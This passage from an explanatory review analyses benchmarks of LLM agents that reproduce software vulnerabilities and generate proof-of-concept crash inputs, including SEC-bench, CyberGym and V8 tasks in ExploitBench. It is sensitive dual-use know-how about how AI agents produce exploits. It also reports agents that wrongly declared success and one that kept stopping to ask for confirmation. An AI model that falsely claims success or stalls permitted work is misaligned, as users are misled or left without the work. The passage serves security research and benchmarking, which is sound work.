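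A published PoC seems to help with web applications. Among the most common types of web flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 82 of the 155 CVEs with a PoC (53%) and 23 of the 80 without one (29%). Across all 841 CVEs, however, it reproduced those without a PoC in their advisory more often. They made up about 49% of the CVEs but 54% of the successes. CVEs with and without a PoC may differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the PoC.

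Ullah and colleagues tested this more directly on 15 CVEs that the system could reliably reproduce with full information. It reproduced 11 of them without the advisory and its PoC, 10 without the patch, and nine with only the description. This 60% looks far better than the 8% in the PHP study, but these were easy cases by design, and CVE-GENIE could read the source code, run the software and try again. (CyberGym also compares different levels of information, for memory errors.)

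Their results also suggest that setup can be about as hard as producing the exploit. In a preliminary trial with 60 CVEs, CVE-GENIE set up 32 correctly (53%) and then produced valid exploits for 16 of those (50%). Ullah and colleagues call setup a critical bottleneck and found that it caused most of the variation between runs.

The team that tested the three agents later built its own system, Cve2PoC. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares it with existing systems on two datasets. The first has 387 CVEs in packages from npm, the main source of shared JavaScript code. The second has 230 CVEs in software written in Go, JavaScript and Python. All the systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

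| System | npm packages | Three languages |
|---|---|---|
| Cve2PoC | 82.9% | 54.3% |
| CAI | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| OpenHands | 55.8% | 22.2% |

Every system did much worse on the second dataset, and the drop was larger than the gap between Cve2PoC and CAI on either dataset. The 82.9% is also weak evidence of performance on web applications, because an npm package doesn't have to run as a website. Test conditions can matter even when the type of software stays the same. PoCGen, which was designed for npm packages, scored 7.8% in this comparison, although the same paper cites a 77% success rate for it on npm packages.

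### Missing information or missing skill

For the models of 2024 and 2025, missing information explains more of the failures on web vulnerabilities. In the PHP study, adding the patch and the relevant functions to the description raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate by 46 percentage points, and guidance added 18. For GPT-4o, the weaker reasoner, each added 30 points. The login experiment is even clearer evidence, because the agents and the flaws stayed the same and a single piece of information raised the success rate from almost zero to half.

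However, very little of this information was secret. People found the relevant functions by reading the source code. A model that sees only a prompt has no access to a function the prompt leaves out, but an agent with the source code can find that function if it is skilled enough. The rise in scores on CVE-Bench, where agents get at most a short description, suggests that this skill has improved a great deal. Better agents can make up for much of what a report leaves out, as the analysts in the 2018 study did when they had enough time, but not for a vulnerable version that no longer exists anywhere.

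## The SEC-bench result of 2025

Lee and colleagues measured PoC production twice, under different conditions. While they were building SEC-bench, the exploiter produced a PoC for 39.4% of the cases that reached it. They then gave the finished test cases to other agents as a benchmark, and the best agent produced a PoC for 18.0% of them.

### From 898 bug reports to 200 test cases

Lee and colleagues started with 38,201 entries from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They kept the 4,836 that had enough documentation, then narrowed those to the 898 that also had a sanitizer report, all in C or C++ projects. The exploiter therefore started with more information than many maintainers have. In Ladle's case, it would start with the report that points to line 212, with or without the soup file.

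| Step | Cases at the start | Successes | Success rate | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the vulnerable version | 898 | 734 | 81.7% | 164 |
| Produce a working PoC | 734 | 289 | 39.4% | 445 |
| Produce a working patch | 289 | 200 | 69.2% | 89 |

Lee and colleagues give the percentages and the first and last counts, and the other numbers are calculated from those. The PoC step accounts for 445 of the 698 lost cases, or 64%. If the exploiter had matched the fixer's 69.2% success rate, and the fixer had kept that rate on the extra cases, about 350 cases would have remained instead of 200. A perfect builder would have raised the total only to about 245, and a perfect fixer to 289.

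The PoC step was clearly the bottleneck, but it is less clear that writing a PoC is harder than building the project or fixing the bug, because the agents had different amounts of help. The builder worked in a container that Lee and colleagues had set up with configuration files adapted from OSS-Fuzz. The fixer usually had a list of the developers' own changes to work from, while the exploiter had existing work to reuse only if the bug report included a good PoC. The ranking may partly reflect that developers provide usable build files and patches more often than bug reporters provide usable PoCs.

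The fixer also never worked on the 445 cases without a PoC. Clear, detailed reports probably make it easier to produce a PoC and to identify the right fix. If so, the 289 cases that reached the fixer were easier than average, and 69.2% is a high estimate of its ability.

The builder may have caused some of the failures at the PoC step. Its main job was to get the software to compile, and it could switch to a different version of the source code if the report seemed to call for one. A program can compile without errors and still lack the reported bug, as Mu and colleagues found with coreutils and PHP. No PoC would work on such a build, and the case would count as the exploiter's failure. The managing agent could send work back for correction, but Lee and colleagues don't say how often a bad build caused the failure.

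The fixing rate also needs a small correction. Lee and colleagues checked the results with scripts and found 17 problematic cases, including some whose patches could not be applied to the chosen version of the code. They corrected all 17 by hand, mostly by looking for a more suitable version. Counting these cases as failures would lower the fixer's rate from 69.2% to about 63%, still far above the exploiter's.

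### Poor reports or difficult software

Lee and colleagues explain the ranking mainly by the material the agents had to read. Building was easiest because project documentation is usually well structured and up to date. Producing a proof-of-concept (PoC) was hardest because of missing, inaccurate or obsolete PoCs. Fixing was in between. It can involve several candidate changes, and an official fix sometimes introduces a new vulnerability.

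In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues use a report for the image-processing software ImageMagick as their example of a troublesome report, and label its PoC "incorrect or missing". The explanation also fits the human record, in which reports often lacked a usable PoC. But Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the 734 cases had a PoC in the bug report, or how often the exploiter succeeded with and without one. Those figures would have let readers test the explanation directly.

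Lee and colleagues give two projects as examples. UPX, a tool that compresses programs, had a success rate of 16.7% at the PoC step. They found that many of the UPX bug reports lacked detailed steps for reproducing the bug, and that the bugs involved complex compressed files that take specialized knowledge to understand. The rate was only 9.7% for the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP language. They attributed this low rate to a very large codebase with many interdependent parts, and to bugs that require a deep understanding of how the interpreter works.

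These reasons include the software itself as well as missing PoCs. The results for other projects provide a rough check. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Project | Purpose | Reports | Built | PoC produced | PoC success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Interpreter | 48 | 31 | 3 | 9.7% |
| UPX | Program compressor | 25 | 24 | 4 | 16.7% |
| OpenJPEG | Image codec | 29 | 29 | 8 | 27.6% |
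| ImageMagick | Image processing | 116 | 110 | 39 | 35.5% |
| GPAC | Multimedia framework | 147 | 101 | 46 | 45.5% |
| LibreDWG | Technical drawings | 71 | 65 | 36 | 55.4% |
| njs | Interpreter | 40 | 30 | 20 | 66.7% |
| FAAD2 | Audio decoder | 20 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |
| mruby | Interpreter | 34 | 33 | 26 | 78.8% |

Two other interpreters, mruby for Ruby and njs for JavaScript inside a web server, are among the projects with the highest success rates. The exploiter produced PoCs for 46 of the 63 cases that compiled in these two projects, or 73%. The rate was 75% for FAAD2, which decodes compressed audio, a task that also takes specialized knowledge. An interpreter or a complicated file format therefore doesn't explain a low rate by itself.

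Lee and colleagues attribute the good results for these three projects to consistently structured code and well-documented vulnerabilities, which fits better with their main explanation, report quality. But mruby and njs are also lightweight interpreters, while PHP is one of the largest projects in the set, so size could matter just as much. A fairer test would compare good and bad reports within the same project, or remove the PoC from some reports and change nothing else. Lee and colleagues also inferred the need for domain knowledge from failed cases and did not test it separately.

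Both examples also rest on few cases. UPX had 4 successes in 24 cases, so one more would have raised its rate from 16.7% to 20.8%, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. PHP's problems also began before the PoC step, since 17 of its 48 cases failed to compile.

UPX and PHP account for only 48 of the 445 failures at the PoC step. ImageMagick and GPAC account for 126, mostly because they had so many reports. Another large group came from projects in which no case passed all three steps. Lee and colleagues leave these projects out of their project results, but subtracting the listed projects from the totals shows that the omitted ones supplied 183 of the 898 reports. The builder compiled about 139 of these, the exploiter produced PoCs for about 17, and the fixer completed none. The success rate of about 12% at the PoC step is bound to be low because the group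 includes only projects with no complete successes. But these projects account for more than a quarter of the failures at this step, and the explanation doesn't discuss them.

### One agent or several

If the exploiter failed because its work was badly organized, a better scaffold should have helped. Lee and colleagues compared their group of agents with CodeAct, a scaffold with a single agent that does everything. Both were built on the same software and attempted the same 50 randomly chosen cases from 23 projects.

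| Step | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 36 of 50 (72.0%) | 45 of 50 (90.0%) |
| PoC | 12 of 36 (33.3%) | 16 of 45 (35.6%) |
| Fix | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| All three steps | 7 of 50 (14.0%) | 13 of 50 (26.0%) |

Dividing the work nearly doubled the number of completed cases and raised the average cost only from $0.72 to $0.82. Almost all of the gain came from the building and fixing steps. The success rate at the PoC step rose by only about two percentage points.

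One possible reason is that the managing agent mainly helped by checking results and sending the work back with comments, which is more useful when a failure contains useful information. A compiler error normally includes the file and line that caused it, so an agent can fix the problem and try again. If a recipe doesn't crash Ladle, the program prints a shopping list, and neither the agent nor its manager learns much about what to change.

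The comparison may slightly understate how much using a group of agents helped with PoCs. The group compiled nine more cases than the single agent did, and software that is hard to compile may also have bugs that are hard to trigger, which would have lowered the group's PoC rate. The samples are also too small to support precise conclusions, especially at the fixing step, which had 12 cases for one system and 16 for the other. Still, better coordination alone seems to have done little for the PoC step, which would be true whether the exploiter lacked information or skill.

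### The 18.0% and 34.0% results

Lee and colleagues turned the 200 surviving cases into a benchmark with two tasks, producing a PoC and writing a patch. They tested the coding agents SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider on all 200, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. OpenHands had the best results on both tasks, with 18.0% for PoCs and 34.0% for patches. These figures are from the version published at the NeurIPS conference; an earlier abstract on a co-author's website gives 12.5% and 31.5%.

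These percentages come from a different test than the construction stage's 39.4% and 69.2%. An agent could attempt a patch even if no agent had solved the PoC task, because the benchmark already included a working PoC for every case. Agents also didn't get the fixer's list of developers' changes, and Lee and colleagues removed patches from the bug reports so that agents couldn't copy them. This made patching much closer to writing a repair from scratch than it had been in the construction stage.

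The exploiter, which was also built on a language model, had already found or written a working PoC for all 200 vulnerabilities. The benchmark agents' failures therefore can't be explained by false reports or unavailable software versions, and their 18.0% success rate looks surprisingly low. The most likely explanation is that the exploiter could use any PoC in the bug report, while the agents had to write their own. If so, many of the exploiter's 289 successes came from finding or repairing an existing PoC, and the gap between the exploiter and the agents is the study's best evidence that a PoC in the report made a large difference. The evidence is indirect, because the scaffolds and spending limits may also have differed, and an agent can fail on a case it solved before.

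It is unclear what information the agents received, because the accounts differ. One part of Lee and colleagues' paper says the PoC task came with a basic description and a sanitizer report. The section on the experiments mentions the vulnerability description, the harness and the code, and refers to call stacks only for patching. The caption to the task instructions says the agent got only the sanitizer error message from the original bug report. The conference slides include the sanitizer report and the command that runs the PoC. The project website describes three levels of information and says the leaderboard results use the fullest, which includes the description and the sanitizer report with its call stack.

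Most of these accounts include the sanitizer report, so the agents probably had it, which would make 18.0% a result under favourable conditions. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SEC-bench, point out that SEC-bench's sanitizer traces can name the vulnerable function, which a security engineer might otherwise have to find. They also criticize the use of fixed rules to grade PoCs.

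To compare models, Lee and colleagues ran nine combinations of agent and model on 80 of the cases. The other two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering.

| Agent | Model | PoC | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| SWE-agent | o3-mini | 10.0% | 31.2% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 3.8% | 26.2% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.8% | 31.2% |
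| OpenHands | o3-mini | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Aider | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Aider | o3-mini | 1.2% | 17.5% |
| Aider | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 11.2% |

All nine did worse on PoCs than on patches, which is stronger evidence for the ranking than one pair of percentages. The exact rates are less reliable. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 8.8% on these 80 cases and 18.0% on the full 200, so the choice of cases made a large difference. Results also varied by chance when Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with o3-mini five times, with an average success rate of 30.0% and a standard deviation of 7.9%. The average suggests that these runs were on the patching task. A small test found no significant effect from memorized answers.

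Spending limits may have lowered the PoC results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SWE-agent and OpenHands were limited to $1.50 per case with this model, and their PoC attempts cost $1.52 and $1.56 on average, so most attempts probably used the whole budget. Their patching attempts averaged $1.29 and $0.61. But spending limits cannot explain the entire gap between PoC and patching results. With o3-mini, SWE-agent spent an average of $0.13 per task, far below its $1.00 limit, and still produced PoCs for 10.0% of cases and patches for 31.2%. Both agents were also limited to 75 rounds of work, which could have stopped some of the cheaper attempts.

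### How much easier was patching?

SEC-bench has a lenient rule for patches, requiring only that the software compile and the original PoC stop working. A patch could stop Ladle from crashing on the soup file by making it reject every recipe that cancels an ingredient. That patch would pass, although it would break a feature that people use.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) checked patches for 112 past bugs in C/C++, Go and Rust software, first against the PoC and then against tests that the project's developers had written along with the real fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, 77.7% of the patches stopped the PoC from working, but only 43.8% passed the developers' tests. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, the figures were 92.0% and 36.0%.

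If the patches in SEC-bench failed in the same proportions, the 34.0% would shrink to about 19%, or to about 13% using only the C and C++ results. Patching would then lose most or all of its lead over the 18.0% for PoCs. The calculation is crude because the bugs and models were different, and because a patch can be secure without behaving exactly as the developers wanted. But it shows that the gap depends heavily on what counts as a good patch.

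The same problem affects newer models. In Le and colleagues' tests, patches from Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. *PatchBench* (2026) adds separate checks of whether a patch is secure and whether the program still behaves correctly. The top three agents stopped more than 97% of the original PoCs but fully solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks.

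OpenHands' patching score on SEC-bench may understate its ability to fix bugs. Lee and colleagues found that 62% of its patching failures were patches in an invalid format, and some of those might have contained a correct repair. For one bug in GPAC, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while SWE-agent and Aider each changed fewer than 10.

Some patch failures had more to do with understanding the code. In one mruby case, SWE-agent traced the problem to a single file, but the reference patch changes three. Other patches didn't compile, often because of a mismatched type, and some agents ran out of time or money while trying to correct them. Aider sometimes produced no patch because the code it had to read exceeded its budget.

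### Why the PoC attempts failed

Lee and colleagues counted the patching failures by type. For PoCs, they described only the main reasons for failure, so readers can't tell how common each one was.

The first is the size of the software. Data is hard to follow through a project with many files, from the point where the program reads it to the faulty code. Yet SEC-bench projects average 564 files, compared with 3,010 in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of ordinary bug-fixing. The total amount of code is similar, at 482,000 lines for SEC-bench and 438,000 for SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than 60% of the tasks in a checked subset of SWE-bench, so it could cope with large projects when the task was to fix an ordinary bug.

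Size probably matters more for a PoC than for a fix, because a fix is often local. The reference patches in SEC-bench change an average of 17 lines in one or two files, and the call stack often shows where to look. In Ladle's case, a programmer would have to know how the program reads a recipe to write the soup file, but might be able to repair the faulty function without that knowledge.

The second reason is that agents often didn't use the supplied harness properly. They ran other commands, and the useful information got lost in long build logs. The third is that they didn't use a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and look at its memory. Lee and colleagues consider such interactive inspection essential for PoCs. But their instructions allowed agents to run the debugger only through prepared scripts, not interactively, so the test conditions may have caused part of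 the problem.

Both failures come from poor tool use rather than from anything the bug report left out, so a better model or scaffold could correct them. The benchmark result therefore fits less well with the explanation that Lee and colleagues gave at the construction stage, where they mostly blamed missing and faulty PoCs.

The SEC-bench paper also suggests that models may struggle because most of the bugs are memory errors that need an input with exactly the right bytes, and language models learn mainly from text. That could explain why models that write good source code still have trouble writing a damaged image or audio file. Results for individual projects in the construction stage neither confirm nor refute this explanation. The exploiter did well on mruby and njs, which take program text as input, but very badly on PHP, whose inputs are also text. It did as well on FAAD2's binary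 audio files as on mruby and njs, but it could reuse PoCs from the bug reports, so this doesn't show that it could write such a file itself.

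## Binary file formats and long inputs

CyberGym is better than SEC-bench's construction stage for testing whether language models have trouble writing binary files, because CyberGym's agents have no PoC to reuse. In the main task, they have to create the whole input from a short description and the source code.

A binary file stores numbers, lengths and codes directly as bytes, so most of it is unreadable in a text editor. Images, audio recordings, fonts and compiled programs are binary files, and many CyberGym tasks require one.

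### What a description leaves out

Suppose a later version of Ladle saves recipes in a binary format. Every file begins with a signature, a short fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the format, and Ladle rejects any file with the wrong one. The ingredients follow in blocks, each beginning with its type and length. Ladle uses each block's length to find the start of the next, so one wrong length can make it misread the rest of the file. Many real formats add checksums, numbers calculated from the file's other bytes so that a program can detect damage.

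A file that triggers the onion bug has to pass all of these checks. It also has to send Ladle the right way at every branch, where the code can take one of two routes, until Ladle reaches the faulty function. The file should break an expectation only there, by making Ladle use the onion again after a later block has cancelled it. If the file has another mistake earlier, Ladle rejects it and the faulty code never runs. If the file breaks no expectation, Ladle prints a shopping list without triggering the bug.

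The whole description of this bug might be "Ladle keeps using an ingredient after a later block cancels it". That would be accurate, but countless files fit it and most would not crash Ladle. The description covers only the last condition for the crash. The agent has to work out the earlier ones from the source code, where they are spread across all the functions that read the file. A fix is usually confined to a smaller part of the code, and the median patch in CyberGym changes only seven lines in one file.

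*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The bug description includes the source file, the function and the mistake, which is an array of the wrong size. It also includes the trigger, which is reading damaged programs for a processor called the TIC30. But it doesn't explain how to make the tool treat a file as a TIC30 program. The tool processed some of the agent's inputs with its code for a different processor, the TIC4X, so those inputs never reached the bug.

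### CyberGym's tasks and first results

Wang and colleagues took their 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, nearly all in C or C++. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The median vulnerability description has 24 words, and the longest has 158. The reference PoCs are between a few bytes and about a million bytes long, with a median of 259 bytes.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix, not from bug reports, and left out how to repair the bug. The information therefore came from people who already understood the problem, unlike the information in many bug reports. When two of the researchers checked 150 descriptions, only six lacked the details needed to locate the bug.

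*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) compared the materials for all 1,507 tasks and found that in 110 of them (7.3%), both the description and the patch pointed to a different bug from the one the reference PoC triggers. An agent that follows such a description may look in the wrong place. But even if agents had failed all 110 tasks, that would explain only a small part of the failures in 2025.

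In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues ran 11 models in the OpenHands scaffold, with at most 100 steps per task. Without extended reasoning, which lets a model think at length before acting, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks (17.9%), followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11.9%) and GPT-4.1 (9.4%). The 11 models together solved 27.2%, counting every task that at least one of them solved.

Extended reasoning helped some models much more than others. On a random subset of 300 tasks, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 7.7% to 22.0%, the highest in the study, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 17.7% to 19.3%. With reasoning, the two models differed by only eight tasks, which may be due to chance. These results are also old. By November 2026, Ding and Wu had measured 85.3% for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

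With GPT-4.1, four scaffolds performed similarly, each solving between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, so they succeeded on largely different tasks. This may be partly because the scaffolds have different strengths and partly because each task was attempted four times instead of once.

The weakest group included three models that other developers had tuned for ordinary software repair. They solved 0.1%, 1.7% and 2.0%, although they do well on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill at repair carries over poorly to this task. Size may also be a reason, since all three models have 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but a general-purpose model with 235 billion also solved only 1.9%. The comparison shows that repair training wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that the training did harm.

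Training for security work has had a much larger effect. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that such training raised one 35-billion-parameter model's CyberGym success rate from 9.75% to 51.29%. A manual check of the attempts suggested that the model had learned to build better-targeted inputs before submitting anything, rather than just guessing more often.

### Adding a crash trace and a patch

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents failed mainly because the descriptions lacked detail. They gave GPT-4.1 four different amounts of information about the same vulnerabilities. If missing detail was the main cause, more information should have fixed most of the failures.

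| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Source code only | 3.5% |
| Source code and description | 9.4% |
| The same, plus the crash trace from the reference PoC | 13.1% |
| The same, plus the patch and the patched source code | 17.1% |

Each addition helped, and the description alone nearly tripled the success rate. But with all of them, the agent still failed 82.9% of the tasks. The crash trace and the patch together usually show where the bug is and what is wrong there, so missing information about the bug is only part of the cause.

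Neither the trace nor the patch contains any of the input file, so the agent still has to work out the signature, the structure and everything else that the program checks before it reaches the bug. In the study of PHP websites, GPT-4o reached 38% when it was given the description, the patch and the relevant functions. That study differs in many ways, one of which is that a web request is usually short text in a format that models know well.

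Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% with only the description and the code, slightly more than GPT-4.1 solved when it also had the trace and the patch. The experiment tested the extra material only with GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how much a stronger model would have gained.

The agent may also have made poor use of what it received. It averaged 10.1 failed file searches per task with the patch, compared with 7.8 with only the description, perhaps partly because it had two copies of the source code to search.

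### Short and long inputs

Wang and colleagues also divided the tasks by the length of the reference PoC. Both models in this comparison worked from the description and the source code.

| Length of the reference PoC | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 bytes | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 99 bytes | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 999 bytes | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 bytes | 6.4% | 9.5% |
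| 10,000 to 99,999 bytes | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 bytes or more | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Both models did far better on the shortest inputs. They succeeded on only about 3% to 15% of tasks with inputs above 100 bytes, which make up 65.7% of all tasks. The published rates imply that tasks with inputs under 10 bytes make up about 4% to 12% of the total but at least about a fifth of GPT-4.1's successes.

The type of memory error mattered much less. Across the ten most common crash types, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate ranged only from 10.6% to 25.0%.

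Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well at producing files of 100 bytes and 100,000 bytes, so length itself probably isn't the obstacle. Most of the drop in its success rate comes before 100 bytes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a longer reference PoC usually means the program reads a more complicated format. An input of under 10 bytes has little room for a format, and the program may accept almost anything.

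In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) later tested 12 versions of the Qwen models, all small enough for a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks, running each version three times per task. The agents succeeded in 68 of 72 runs on the two tasks where the reference PoC is an empty file, but in only three of 72 on the two tasks with reference PoCs of about 250,000 bytes.

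Across all ten tasks, the correlation between reference length and success was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every longer reference went with a lower success rate. Without the two empty files, it was −0.74. García-Carrasco and colleagues think that length is a proxy for the number of format requirements a file must meet. One exception in their results supports this. The agents solved a task with a 17-byte reference in 15 of 36 runs, but one with an 817-byte reference in 25. The 17-byte file still has to begin with the right signature.

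The reference PoC can also be longer than the bug requires. Fuzzing doesn't require short inputs, so unless somebody trims the file afterwards, much of it may be unrelated to the bug. CyberGym's longest reference is exactly 1,048,576 bytes (2^20), which looks more like a size limit in the fuzzer than a requirement of the bug. Desai and colleagues found that their agent's working inputs often differed in length from the fuzzer's. A task in the bottom row of the table may therefore have a much shorter solution that nobody has looked for.

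### Text and binary inputs

A more direct test would compare programs that read text with programs that read binary files. Desai and colleagues provide some evidence in their project-level results for 203 CyberGym tasks. They compared their own system with a GPT-5 agent that had the description and the crash trace. The GPT-5 agent solved 56 of the tasks (28%), including 19 of the 105 in binutils, where most inputs are compiled programs.

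It did well on two projects that read mainly text, solving four of five tasks in the configuration library libucl and three of four in Kamailio, which handles internet phone calls. It solved one of 15 tasks in three libraries for audio and compressed data (libsndfile, FAAD2 and miniz). It solved none of the four FAAD2 tasks, although SEC-bench's exploiter did well on that project when it could reuse PoCs.

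These numbers are small, and the projects differ in more than their file formats. The agent also solved 10 of 23 tasks in GPAC, which reads binary video files. The results are consistent with binary formats being an obstacle, but the GPAC result shows that some formats are harder than others.

Success also depends on the agent's tools. Desai and colleagues built a system that combines an agent with automatic program analysis. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 130 of the 203 tasks, including 64 in binutils and three of the four in FAAD2. The system received the bug's location but no description or crash trace. The scoring was looser than CyberGym's usual rule, because a crash in the vulnerable version generally counted as a success even if the patched version crashed too.

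### An image file that needed a valid signature

One successful attempt shows where an agent can learn a file format. Wang and colleagues describe a task in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. The bug is in the code for MNG, an animated relative of the PNG image format. The description names the faulty function and says the program doesn't check whether one kind of block is long enough.

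The agent, OpenHands with GPT-4.1, first searched the source code for the names in the description. It found the function and the part that handles the block. It then knew which code to target, but it still needed an MNG file that the program would accept.

The agent then found a sample file among the project's own test files. It installed a tool for viewing the file's raw contents and learned what a valid signature looks like and how a block begins. It then wrote a very small file with the same signature and a faulty block.

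The first version caused no crash because a fault in the block made the program skip the vulnerable code. After the agent changed the block slightly, AddressSanitizer reported a buffer overflow. The agent had taken the final condition from the description and most of the rest of the input from the sample file.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used the same task, so their runs can be used to check how often the signature was the problem. In almost all of the 36 runs they examined, the agent named the right function and the missing check within its first few messages, but the results still varied widely.

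| Signature in the agent's files | Runs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the first file | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong at first, corrected later | 7 | 3 |
| Never correct | 13 | 0 |

More than half of the runs began with the wrong signature. In the runs that the paper describes in detail, the model used the first byte of PNG's signature, probably because PNG is far more common. GraphicsMagick rejected these files before it reached the faulty code, so they could not trigger the bug even if the model understood it correctly.

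The agents had trouble noticing this because the program responded the same way whether it rejected a file or read it without crashing. One agent submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong signature, and ran out of time. Another submitted 27 unsuccessful files before it looked at the raw contents of its files and noticed the mistake. It corrected the signature, and the next file crashed the program. Eight of the 23 runs with a correct signature still failed, because other parts of the file could also be wrong.

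Sample files helped in another case that Wang and colleagues describe. GPT-4.1 copied an image from the project's test files, altered it with a script and triggered the bug. Claude Sonnet 4, which did much better overall, tried many different files on the same task but failed. Three weaker models kept generating malformed files and also failed. Knowing the format isn't always enough, however. In a task involving HDF5, a format for scientific data, GPT-4.1 compiled the project and used an existing library to create proper HDF5 files but never triggered the bug.

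### Common ways of failing

Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands with GPT-4.1 stopped before succeeding in about 30% of cases, either because it gave up or because it wrongly declared success. In one such case, involving the network analysis program Wireshark, it concluded after a few dozen steps that no input file was likely to trigger the bug.

In about 19% of cases, the agent tried to write out a very long PoC in full when a short script could have generated it. This could exceed the response length limit, which cut off the command and caused an error. A model that writes a file character by character will hit that limit long before the file reaches 100,000 bytes.

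Some agents failed for reasons largely unrelated to file formats, such as printing files so large that they filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Others asked the user for information they could have found in the code. OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation, which partly explains its 2.5% success rate.

Many other runs used up their steps. With Claude Sonnet 4, most successes came between steps 20 and 80, while nearly half of all runs ended near the 100-step limit without success. By then the agents were often still reading code and trying new files.

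More attempts may not have helped much. Among the runs that submitted at least one file, García-Carrasco and colleagues found that 48.5% succeeded with the first. When the first file failed, the second succeeded 14.8% of the time, and each later file succeeded only about 3% of the time. The success rate fell partly because the easy tasks were already solved by then. The rest of the decline is consistent with the image file example, where an agent could submit hundreds of variations without checking the one part that was wrong.

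## Language interpreters and kernels

Agents have also struggled with programs that read source code, which suggests that binary formats are not the main obstacle. Language models write JavaScript fluently, and a script needs no signature or checksum. But the PHP interpreter had one of the lowest success rates in SEC-bench, and JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run the scripts on web pages, remained difficult in the benchmarks of 2026. Agents did much better on the Linux kernel, even though it is also very large and complicated.

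### How a script acts on a JavaScript engine

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the main parts of an engine in *When Flaws Cascade*. The engine first translates the script into compact instructions called bytecode, which an interpreter starts to run at once. If some of the code runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns it into faster machine code while the script is still running. A garbage collector finds and frees memory that the script no longer uses.

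The JIT compiler gains much of its speed by making assumptions about the program. If a variable has held only whole numbers so far, the compiler may produce code that works only for whole numbers. The engine has to check that the assumption still holds, and a mistake in that check can make it treat one type of data as another.

Suppose Ladle could run small scripts that scale recipes. After scaling many recipes in grams, it might create a shortcut that works only in grams. The bug might be that another part of Ladle can switch a recipe to cups without cancelling the shortcut. The script's author has to write ordinary instructions that lead Ladle to create the shortcut and then mistakenly leave it in place, because no command does either directly. With the binary recipe file, the author could write the faulty value directly.

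A script likewise has only indirect influence over when a real engine compiles code, how it arranges objects in memory and when it collects garbage. Ma and colleagues studied 241 serious vulnerabilities in four engines. The most common causes were mishandled types (31.5%), mishandled data structures (29.5%) and errors in the optimization algorithms (18.7%).

In 27.4% of the cases, the engine misbehaved without crashing, for example by calculating a wrong result, which is a problem for an agent that is waiting for a crash. Ma and colleagues traced how such logical errors can lead to memory errors later, so a script may get everything right except the last step and look the same as a useless one. The sample favoured high-severity bugs and those that earned a reward, so the share could differ among ordinary bugs.

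### Reaching the faulty code is often not enough

Wong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation*, examined 35 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In 31, one function or phase of the engine set up a condition that another then used or broke. In 12, a side effect changed something that other code still relied on. A harmless run and a vulnerable one can execute the same lines of code and differ only in the engine's internal state, which consists of the values it holds in memory and how they are arranged.

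This makes a sanitizer report less helpful than it was for Ladle's onion bug, because the call stack may not include the function where the error originated.

*ExploitBench* measures separately whether an agent reaches the code and whether it triggers the bug. Its 41 tasks are all V8 vulnerabilities, and the agent gets a short description and the patch but no PoC. The table counts a task if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs.

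| Model | Reached the patched code | Triggered the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 |

Every model in the table reached the right code in nearly every task, since the patch shows where it is. The models differed in how often they could then trigger the bug. Even Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached the code in 40 of the 41 tasks, but it triggered the bug in only five.

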